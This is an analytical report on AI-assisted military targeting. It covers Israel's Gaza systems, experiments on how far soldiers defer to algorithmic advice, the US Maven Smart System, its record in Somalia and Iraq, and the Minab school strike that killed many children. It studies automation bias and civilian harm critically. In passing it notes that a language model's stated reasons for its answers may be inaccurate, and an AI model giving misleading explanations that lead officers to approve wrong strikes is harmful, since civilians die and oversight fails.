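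In a harsher version of this argument, Schwarz says that AI gave the Israeli military a separate justification for each target, which made mass killing seem legitimate to people who cared about the rules. One of his interviewees said that AI had outperformed intelligence officers in a live test, and that relying on the officers would have led him to bomb more innocent people. But AI could make fewer errors per target without reducing the total number of deaths. If the error rate falls from 20% to 10% while the number of targets rises from 100 to 1,000, wrongful attacks increase from 20 to 100.

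Supporters of the technology reply that speed can save lives. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told The Washington Post that the faster Israel destroys its enemy's capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. He may be right, but the war in Gaza had already lasted more than a year when the Post published his comment.

Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter limits on strikes that rely on these systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if it would kill more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. The officers in Gaza also described fixed limits, but the army used them to approve strikes in bulk. Shereshevsky admits that a high-value target would be hard to define, and that an enemy might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians. The proposal would matter to any army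 with fast targeting software, including the US military with its Maven Smart System.

Shereshevsky leaves open whether Israel would have caused much less destruction without AI. According to +972 Magazine's first investigation, Israel attacked at most about 120 targets a day in the 2014 war, 136 a day in 2021 and 429 a day in the first 35 days of the current war. Intelligence sources said the air force ran out of targets with military value in both earlier wars.

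The Gospel was already in use in 2021, though, and a former chief of staff said it produced 100 targets a day, whereas the army had previously produced 50 a year. The army still ran short of targets after ten days of fighting, so faster software cannot easily explain the whole increase. By late 2023 the army had also widened its definition of a target to include the homes of junior militants. In the first five days of the war, almost half of the 2,687 targets it bombed were "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Sources said the army attacked these partly to put pressure on civilians. The military says the attacks had legitimate military targets.

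## Experiments on when soldiers follow an algorithm

The accounts from Gaza don't show how readily soldiers defer to software, because nobody recorded what each officer would have decided without it. In an experiment, researchers can give similar people the same case and change only whether the advice comes from a person or a program. They can also deliberately make some of the advice wrong. Since 2023, researchers have run such experiments with military personnel in Israel, the United States and Australia. They mostly found less deference than critics of military AI expected, although some designs gave people little reason to defer.

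### A replica targeting system in Israel

The largest of these projects is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. They built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether people would defer more to intelligence from AI because it seems objective and efficient.

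The participants were instead more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated this gap, but he does not give its original size in his summary.

The paper's abstract, which the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, calls these details "explainable AI" features and says they also led to more thoughtful evaluations. A reader who commented on Schneier's post describes them as three points of source data. If that is right, participants learned more about where the data came from than about how the software had weighed it. Armed forces could provide such details even for a neural network that nobody can explain. The same reader noted that men, political conservatives and people who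 felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Explaining the software would not remove those differences.

The researchers call the gap algorithm aversion, and they found no automation bias. Both conclusions come from comparing AI with human sources, so they don't show whether participants trusted either source too much. If one in five recommendations were wrong, and people approved 95% of all recommendations from human officers and 90% of all recommendations from AI, the comparison would show algorithm aversion. But out of 100 AI recommendations, 20 would be wrong and people would refuse only 10, so they would approve at least half of the wrong ones.

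The gap could also mean that people trusted human officers too much, and some extra caution about AI may be reasonable when a mistake could kill many civilians. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Its result still counts against the common assumption that officers will automatically trust a machine more than a colleague.

### Cadets identify aircraft

To measure automation bias more directly, researchers need cases with a known right answer. *What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn and colleagues, reports an experiment that used pictures of aircraft. In May 2025, the researchers invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take part for a little course credit, and 236 completed the survey.

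Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The experiment recorded this first judgement. An adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then gave an answer, and the cadet could keep or change their own. Cadets were told that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. Everyone did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real rounds, a few of them without advice.

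For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used answers that Horowitz and Kahn collected in 2022 from 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). The comparison included only the 702 people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
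| Did not switch to correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted estimate of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates are about twice the raw percentages, mainly because they have different denominators. Kahn and colleagues analysed only the easier rounds, in which participants could see all the features they needed. Each cadet had five such rounds, and AI advice appeared in about 44% of rounds, so the whole group had roughly 520 easier rounds with AI advice. The 516 rounds therefore seem to be all of these, whether the advice was right or wrong.

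The advice was wrong in about half of these rounds. The raw rates are 7.8% (20 of 258) and 18.0% (143 of 796). They are close to the adjusted estimates, which use only rounds with wrong advice and allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and experience of it. The adjusted estimates are a better measure of how often bad advice changed someone's answer. The difference between cadets and the public is too large to put down to chance.

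### Did the cadets reject good advice?

The 44.4% figure is harder to interpret. If about 258 rounds had correct advice, cadets did not switch in 229 of them, or 89%. That would make the cadets very stubborn, unless most of them already had the right answer.

Cadets probably already agreed with the correct advice in most rounds. They were right 77% of the time in practice. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 of the 258 rounds. In the other 59 or so, they changed their answer in 29 and kept it in about 30. On these assumptions, cadets rejected correct advice in about 6% of all the rounds analysed, not 44%.

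Under the same assumptions, the cadets appear to have distinguished good advice from bad quite well. They accepted correct advice about half the time when their own answer was wrong, but gave up a correct answer only about 10% of the time when the advice was wrong (20 out of 199). The true rates depend on how accurate the cadets were under time pressure. Kahn and colleagues concluded that rejecting good advice was much more common than following bad advice, and that West Point training had not reduced it. The counts are weak evidence for either claim. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

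Calling any of these refusals algorithm aversion is also problematic, because even participants who ignored the advice completely were not relying on the machine less than its accuracy warranted. The advice was right half the time, which is no better than a coin toss when there are only two possible answers. Participants didn't know how often it was right, but ignoring it completely would have been the best policy.

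### Training, or three more years of AI

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's military and AI training may explain why cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, though they say they can't prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were much better at the task. The public sample scored 52% in practice, barely above guessing, and people who are guessing have more reason to listen to an adviser. Practice scores had no significant effect in the adjusted analysis, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

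The three-year gap between the surveys is harder to deal with. Kahn and colleagues argue that identifying aircraft takes no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little since 2022. The first argument is sound for the task of identifying aircraft, but it doesn't cover how people saw the AI adviser, because the words "AI algorithm" may have meant something quite different to them in 2022, before chatbots came into wide use. They accept that newer tools explain some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI. All the cadets answered in 2025 and all the civilians in 2022, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of training from the effect of those three years.

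A comparison among the cadets avoids this problem. They switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told testing was unfinished. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the difference between the two conditions is more reliable than the rates themselves. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. Among the public, the description of testing had hardly any effect.

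One sentence about testing changed how the cadets behaved, which is encouraging for people who want soldiers to rely on test results. But the sentence was misleading in this experiment, because advisers described as extensively tested were wrong just as often as the others. A supplier's exaggerated claim could have the same effect on a real unit, so somebody independent needs to check what soldiers are told about a system's testing.

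### Labels on a gunner's screen

Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra tested software that labels objects on a video screen (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). They asked trainee officers to imagine protecting a patrol with a remote-controlled gun. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which someone appeared with a weapon, a camera or a phone, and could either click a mouse to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none.

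In August 2024, 54 trainees watched clear video, and the labels had no detectable effect. The researchers suspected that the trainees could see too well to need help, so in September they showed darker, blurred clips to another 27 trainees. The labels again made no statistically significant difference.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
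| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Wrong label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

With blurred video, trainees did best when the labels were wrong, almost certainly by chance. For a blurred clip of an armed man in uniform, the researchers' model gave a 90% chance of a correct decision with a correct label, 87% with a wrong one and 70% with none. Differences of that size would matter a great deal in battle, but the samples were too small to confirm or exclude them.

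The trainees also had good reason to ignore the labels. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article on the same experiments, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues add that the briefing warned participants that labels could be wrong, and about half of them were. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake. That was sensible here, though it would be an overreaction to a system that is right 95% of the time.

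The most worrying result concerns an unusually shaped camera that many trainees mistook for a rifle. When a man in uniform held the camera, the model estimated only a 32% chance of a correct decision with clear video and 20% with blurred video, meaning most trainees would have shot him. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless describe the trainees as hesitant to fire. They report that 96% of decisions were right when the correct choice was to hold fire and 69% when it was to shoot. These figures fit the rest of their data only if they mean that 96% of decisions to hold fire were right and 69% of decisions to shoot were right, which would mean the trainees were too quick to shoot.

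A correct label on the camera might have saved the man's life, but we can't tell whether labelling it helped, because the model estimated a single average effect of labels in each set of clips. Most trainees were confident in their decisions even when they were wrong. People this confident may never see an explanation that appears only when they ask for it.

### What senior officers say they trust

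In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied more senior people: officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He asked about their trust instead of observing their decisions. In October 2023, he described to them an imaginary war against a powerful enemy in which the US Army used a new AI technology. The officers rated their trust in nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

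This method is called a conjoint experiment. The versions differed at random in nine features, including precision, autonomy, purpose and the number of civilian casualties. Because each feature varied independently of the others, Lushenko could estimate its effect by comparing average ratings. For example, systems with maximum precision scored 0.70 on average and those with moderate precision 0.59:

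effect of maximum precision = 0.70 − 0.59 = 0.11

Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a person. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and international regulation increased their trust. Civilian casualties had the strongest effect, with the highest level reducing trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. One officer wrote of strike systems with no human to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy."

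The officers evidently cared about performance, control and consequences. Lushenko's nine features did not include explanations, so his results don't show how much accuracy officers would give up to understand a system's reasons. He also told the officers how many civilians the technology had harmed, which a commander can't know before an attack.

Stated trust may not predict behaviour either. In the Australian experiment, participants said in 45% of their answers that wrong labels on blurred video had a negative effect on their decision, compared with 34% for clear video. Their actual decisions showed no sign of this.

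### When approval rises

None of these experiments shows whether explanations help soldiers make better decisions.

| Experiment | What researchers measured | Scored against a right answer? | Tested explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Black Box Warfare* | Approval of strikes | Not in the published summaries | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | Changes of answer after advice | Yes | No |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Decisions to shoot | Yes | No |
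| Lushenko | Stated trust | No | No |

The Israeli experiments come closest, but they report that detail removed the difference in approval between human and AI sources. That is good only if the additional strikes people approved were the right ones. In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. Officers approve 60 of the 100 without explanations and 75 with them, the same number as when the advice comes from a human, but these totals don't show whether the 15 additional approvals were right.

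| | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Correct decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| With explanations that help | 70 | 5 | 85 |
| With explanations that only reassure | 55 | 20 | 55 |

If a study measured success by counting approvals, the last two rows would score the same, even though officers in the last row approve every wrong recommendation. Participants evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully, which is encouraging, but people can think carefully about a misleading explanation and still accept it.

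Experiments with civilians give reasons to worry about this. In the used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, people followed advice more often when they saw that its two sources agreed, although agreement did not make the advice more accurate. The advice was right 75% of the time, so unless people could tell good advice from bad, every 100 extra acceptances would include about 25 mistakes, which may be tolerable when pricing cars. In the study of matching papers with reviewers, people who saw highlights thought the highlights helped but made worse decisions. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which unfaithful explanations led people to accept more wrong recommendations.

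Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that simplistic or hard-to-process explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users check the output themselves work best against automation bias. An armed force might therefore do better to show an analyst the date of an image and ask for a second source than to display a paragraph of reasons.

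Even with good checking, a person and a machine together may not do better than either alone. Lushenko cites research which found that such teams tend to do worse than the more capable of the two. A human reviewer could make the results worse by overruling software that is clearly better at a narrow task, and the software could make them worse if the human is better. An armed force needs separate scores for the person, the software and the two together to know whether either is happening.

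### What a short experiment leaves out

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, too short to produce the fatigue of a long shift. The cadets had to look quickly, but only ten times, whereas an analyst in a busy targeting centre may face hundreds of recommendations. Some of the Australian trainees found the clips drawn out and felt no urgency, which the researchers think may have made them rely less on the labels.

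Speed is one of the main concerns about fielded systems. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave this warning at a hearing in Washington in September 2026. If explanations help soldiers in a calm experiment, that benefit could disappear when the next recommendation is already waiting.

The cadets also had no commander telling them to accept the algorithm's answer or asking why they had cleared so few targets that day. Kahn and colleagues point out that if soldiers trust a system too much because they are following procedures, the mistake is the organisation's and not the operator's. They suggest studying this with teams. An experiment on individuals could find no automation bias even in an army whose rules produce the same errors.

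No one in these experiments had to live with the consequences of their decisions. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to escape guilt if things go wrong. A participant who shoots an actor in a video probably feels little guilt. Real responsibility might make officers more careful, or more tempted to let the software decide.

The high error rates in the West Point and Australian experiments probably also reduced automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Someone who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row is likely to check the next one less carefully than a trainee who has just seen a phone labelled as a gun. The West Point researchers also couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people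 miss something because the machine raised no alert.

Researchers have a practical reason to make advice wrong so often. Suppose they want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups that follow wrong advice 8% and 18% of the time, roughly the gap between the cadets and the public. Using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of rounds with wrong advice that each group needs is about

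n ≈ 7.84 × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.10² ≈ 173

Each group needs about 350 rounds in total if half of the advice is wrong, 1,730 if 10% is wrong, and 17,300 if 1% is wrong. The true numbers would be higher, because several rounds from the same person provide less information than the same number from different people.

Few academics can get that much of soldiers' time, but armed forces could collect the data during ordinary training. They could occasionally insert wrong recommendations into long, realistic shifts and record each person's judgement before and after the advice. Some crews could be given explanations and others only the sources. The armed forces would then learn how often their own people catch the errors of a system that is nearly always right.

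## The US Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System (MSS) puts many of the US military's sources of intelligence on one map, uses AI to mark possible targets, and helps staff plan strikes on them. It is a decision-support system, so people approve the strikes. The software company Palantir builds MSS, which grew out of Project Maven, a project the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to troops in the field. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that MSS had passed 100,000 users by September 2026. Very few of these users could explain how its neural networks reach an answer, so the system's spread is a good test of the claim that people will not use what they cannot understand.

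### From sensor to strike

The system starts by collecting data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The system can combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to gather these from separate systems, sometimes as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven at the start, said in 2026 that people had spent 97% of their time gathering the data and 3% analysing it.

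Users can now move between the sources without leaving the map, but they don't all see the same things. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that MSS restricts data and changes the display according to a person's role and clearance. This lets allies share the system, but it also means an officer could see a target on the map without seeing the intercepted message that put it there. CSIS describes live feeds but not how the map marks older information, which a lawyer checking a target would most want to know.

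Neural networks search the satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst can look at the picture inside the box and confirm or reject the label. This is a big improvement on the Patriot screens of 2003, which showed crews only a symbol. But the analyst can't see what the network responded to in the picture, and a label with a high confidence score can still be wrong. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn in *Beyond Targeting*, a later CSET study, that operators generally have no tools to alert them when an output is more likely to be wrong.

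Analysts have even less chance of checking what the software did not mark. In 2022, an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. If analysts look only where the software has drawn boxes, an armed force will seldom find out what it missed.

Even when Maven correctly detects a vehicle, the commander may not know who is inside. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers driving home. The attack killed both friends and blew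 off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but an explanation of how it did so would not have helped the commander identify the people inside.

Staff then filter the possible targets down to lawful ones and rank them by priority. For each target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it, and a planner can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Anyone can check numbers like these if the underlying data are complete. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a similar tool for planning air missions, which finds two suitable aircraft and two available pilots. The pilots' qualifications are in the squadron's own files, so someone still has to ask whether the pilots are allowed to fire the missile. Once a person approves a strike, MSS can send the order directly to an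 artillery unit.

Palantir later added language models. Until at least spring 2026, the model was Claude, made by Anthropic, which is now in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Analysts can use such a model to answer questions about documents, suggest courses of action, or look for patterns across thousands of detections. An analyst can check one detection against its image in seconds, but checking the thousands behind a pattern would take days. The reasons a language model gives for its answer may also be inaccurate.

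### From a poor first test to every command

Google was an early partner in Project Maven and withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested against developing AI for the military. Their protest wasn't about whether users could understand the software, so it is not evidence for the claim.

Reactions within the armed forces were mixed. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from users in military intelligence, but the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) describes a slower adoption. In their discussions of the book, the University of Texas website Ethics Unwrapped calls the adoption "halting", and The Cipher Brief notes that officers argued over whether Maven was even a weapons system.

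The turning point for MSS came at the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice. In 2020, its commander, General Michael Kurilla, directed it to become the Army's first AI-enabled corps, according to MeriTalk (2024). The first trial of MSS that August did not go especially well. The corps kept testing it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers find targets, choose between them and eventually fire live rounds at practice targets. Developers worked alongside the soldiers and updated the software in 90-day cycles. By 2022, MSS was central to how the corps chose targets.

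The best-known claim about the system, from Probasco's study, is that about 20 people using MSS matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. This compares an exercise with a war, and armed forces' sensors and networks improved in the two decades between them. The comparison also measures efficiency, which is how Kurilla judged the project's progress. It doesn't show whether the 20 people chose the right targets more often than the 2,000 did.

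C4ISRNet reports that Kurilla took parts of the system with him when he went on to lead Central Command. By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences. On 9 March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that MSS would become a program of record, meaning a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget.

By then, the United States was using MSS in its war with Iran, where it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, and he linked the increase to the war. But the number had already grown 2.5-fold in the eight months before January, from about 20,000 in May 2025, and it only doubled in the eight months after, so the war didn't raise the rate of growth.

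### What won users over

Officials in these accounts mostly talk about speed, and nobody says that users came to accept the software because it explained its answers. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them in minutes with possible targets already marked.

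Orders also played a part in the adoption of MSS. Kurilla told his corps to adopt AI before MSS worked well, and Feinberg's memo committed the whole department to MSS. Stanley said that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Analysts who have lost their old tools have to use the new one, whether or not they trust it. *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025* (Albon, 2025) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produced Maven's vision models, was still trying to build its own staff's trust in AI that year.

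Familiarity with the system probably also mattered in the 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. They learned when the system was likely to fail without learning why it produced any particular output, much as Wood expects of soldiers who act as handlers. However, most of the 100,000 later users don't have a developer working alongside them.

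The Israeli analysts whom Schwarz describes distrusted bare probabilities and were harder to persuade. One likely reason is that a score is harder to check than a labelled image. An analyst who sees a yellow box around a truck can confirm that it is a truck, but cannot confirm a score of 87 by looking at a person's phone records.

MSS seems to have spread mainly because of its speed and orders to use it, although the evidence comes largely from officials and developers who have reasons to praise it. People clearly will use software whose workings they don't understand. They may still be reluctant to rely on an output they can't check, but most of what MSS marks in images doesn't test this, because users can check it by looking at the image.

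### Old accuracy figures and new speed figures

The most quoted accuracy figures date from 2024, when Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Developers have updated the software many times since. CSIS reports that Maven's performance has improved dramatically but gives no accuracy figure.

The models' accuracy depends on conditions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Manson's book reports that the first generation of models was less than 30% accurate, and sometimes less than 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that accuracy can still fall below 30% in deserts such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, but does not date the measurement.

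| Published | Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | About 20 people instead of more than 2,000 | Staff needed to match a 2003 targeting cell | Probasco |
| March 2026 | Below 30% at worst | Accuracy in desert terrain | Airwars |
| 2026 | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Detection by the first models in new terrain | Bot Mutiny, citing Manson |
| 2026 | More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck in Iran with the system's help | CSIS |
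| September 2026 | 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck in Iran with the system's help | Harper |

Officials have said how many targets US forces struck in the war with Iran, but not how many of them were the right targets. If 1% of the 13,000 were wrong, there would have been 130 mistaken strikes, and at 5% there would have been 650. A commander deciding how much checking to demand needs to know which is closer to the truth. Even an up-to-date accuracy figure for the vision models wouldn't show how many strikes were mistaken, because people review the boxes and a correctly labelled building can still be the wrong one to attack.

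### More strikes in Somalia

Palantir told Airwars and the news site The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Their joint investigation, published in November 2026, found no evidence that introducing AI had reduced harm in Somalia. The investigation appeared both as Shabibi's article and as The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026).

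Maven's AI reached a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. The analysis compared the alleged US strikes that Airwars recorded in the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's summary gives the results.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

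Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths in 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 out of 64 to a little over 30 out of 153, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

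Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have increased strikes and deaths even without AI. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

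The strike counts are uncertain too. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 information, so the people recording the strikes changed partway through the later period. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars may attribute other forces' strikes to the United States, though its main example is from 2023.

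The analysis therefore cannot show that Maven caused more deaths. It also could not have detected a modest benefit, because looser rules might have hidden it. A better test would compare similar strikes in the same country with and without AI. Only the US military could do this, and only if it recorded which strikes used AI.

Outsiders now have less information than they did in 2019. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) describes a record year of bombing and reports that in 2025 US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

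### "No way of knowing"

A case from Iraq suggests that the military does not always keep such records. In February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven had helped to identify targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

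When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a military spokesperson first replied that there was no indication that anyone had used AI in choosing the target, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Only the second answer is consistent with a missing record. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used in choosing targets.

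An investigator in this position can't find out why the software marked the car, because nobody can establish whether it did. A saved copy of what the analyst saw would be more useful than any method of explaining neural networks. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the NGA, said in 2025 that his agency had since created a standard notice for intelligence products generated by AI. This should help officers who read the products, whereas commanders in Gaza received reports that didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm. The notice would help an investigator only if it were also included in the file on the strike.

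### A thousand decisions an hour

In 2024, Probasco wrote that Army leaders wanted units using MSS to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. A year later, according to Airwars, Whitworth said the system could already support that rate. If 20 people shared the work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds. Many decisions would be easy dismissals, which would leave more time for hard cases, but only if people could quickly tell which cases were hard.

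Faster software can leave analysts more time to check targets. Cukor estimated that an analyst on a ten-hour shift used to spend only 18 minutes on analysis. If MSS cut data gathering to half the shift, the analyst would have 300 minutes for analysis, almost 17 times as much. The time spent on each target would still depend on how many targets the commander wants.

An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again. Each target would still get about 1.7 times as much analysis as before if there were ten times as many targets, but only a third as much if there were fifty times as many.

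Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco support wider use of systems like the Maven Smart System (MSS), but warn that leaders who see how quickly software moves information may underestimate the people and time that judgement still requires. Officers learn, sometimes through painful experience, to double-check the information they receive. MSS should make checking easier because the sources are all in one place, but officers may skip it if they believe the system has already cross-checked everything.

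Staff previously copied information between spreadsheets and slides, which had its own dangers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that mixing up versions of a target list could lead to civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. Software can remove such mistakes. CSIS goes further and concludes that MSS can speed up decisions without making analysis or judgement worse, but it does not measure either.

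Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can turn processes that took hours or days into seconds. The accounts of MSS are consistent with his claim about who decides. But the officer in Gaza who called himself a stamp of approval also made a decision about each target, and Cooper's statement doesn't cover how much a person has seen before deciding.

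Central Command could provide better evidence by publishing how often its reviewers reject targets the software marks and how often those rejections are correct. If the software were wrong about one target in twenty and reviewers rejected only one in a thousand, they would miss nearly all of its mistakes.

The 13,000 targets in Iran average about 342 a day, but this strike rate doesn't show how carefully people checked them, because staff can prepare targets long before a war and may have spent days on some. Early preparation allows more careful checking, but the evidence may be out of date by the time of the attack. The strike on a school in Minab raised the same concern.

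## The strike on the school in Minab

A US Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The main problem was old evidence. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and the US target database still listed it as a military site.

Amnesty International reports that US and Israeli strikes across Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. The provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. It was a Saturday, the start of the Iranian working week. Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, most of them girls aged 7 to 12, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis by Joseph Orenstein. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes satellite images that show at least six precise strikes inside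 the naval base and a seventh on the school. The weapon therefore seems to have worked as intended, and the mistake was in the choice of target.

### How many people died

Iranian state media gave the highest count, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). Orenstein puts the dead at 165 or more, including teachers and parents. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) gives more than 150, of whom 120 were children. A Bloomberg investigation in September found that at least 123 children had died, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The anonymous website Iran Prism (2026) reports the lowest figure, 58, which is the number of victims the human rights group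 Hengaw had identified by name after three weeks. The site treats the gap between that figure and Iran's total as a sign that Iran inflated the total.

A list of confirmed names gives only a minimum, though, and Amnesty could not speak to witnesses and families because Iran had shut down the internet. The figure of 168 children is also doubtful. If only 170 pupils were present, nearly all of them would have died, and even if 264 were present, 64% would have died. According to Iran Prism, Iran put the total number of dead at about 168, so some reports may have mistaken that total for the number of children killed.

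### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images show the building's history. The dates below come from Wikipedia's *2026 Minab school attack*, Newswav, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. The last row comes from CNN's reporting, as retold by Reed (2026) in *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*.

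| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The building stands inside the wall of the naval compound |
| September 2016 at the latest | A new wall separates it from the base, with three entrances of its own and no checkpoint |
| 2017 | Google Earth shows an outdoor play area |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes the changes in a digital tool that has no link to the target database |
| Shortly before the strike | Senior officers receive messages that the intelligence is years old, and the targets go on the strike list anyway |

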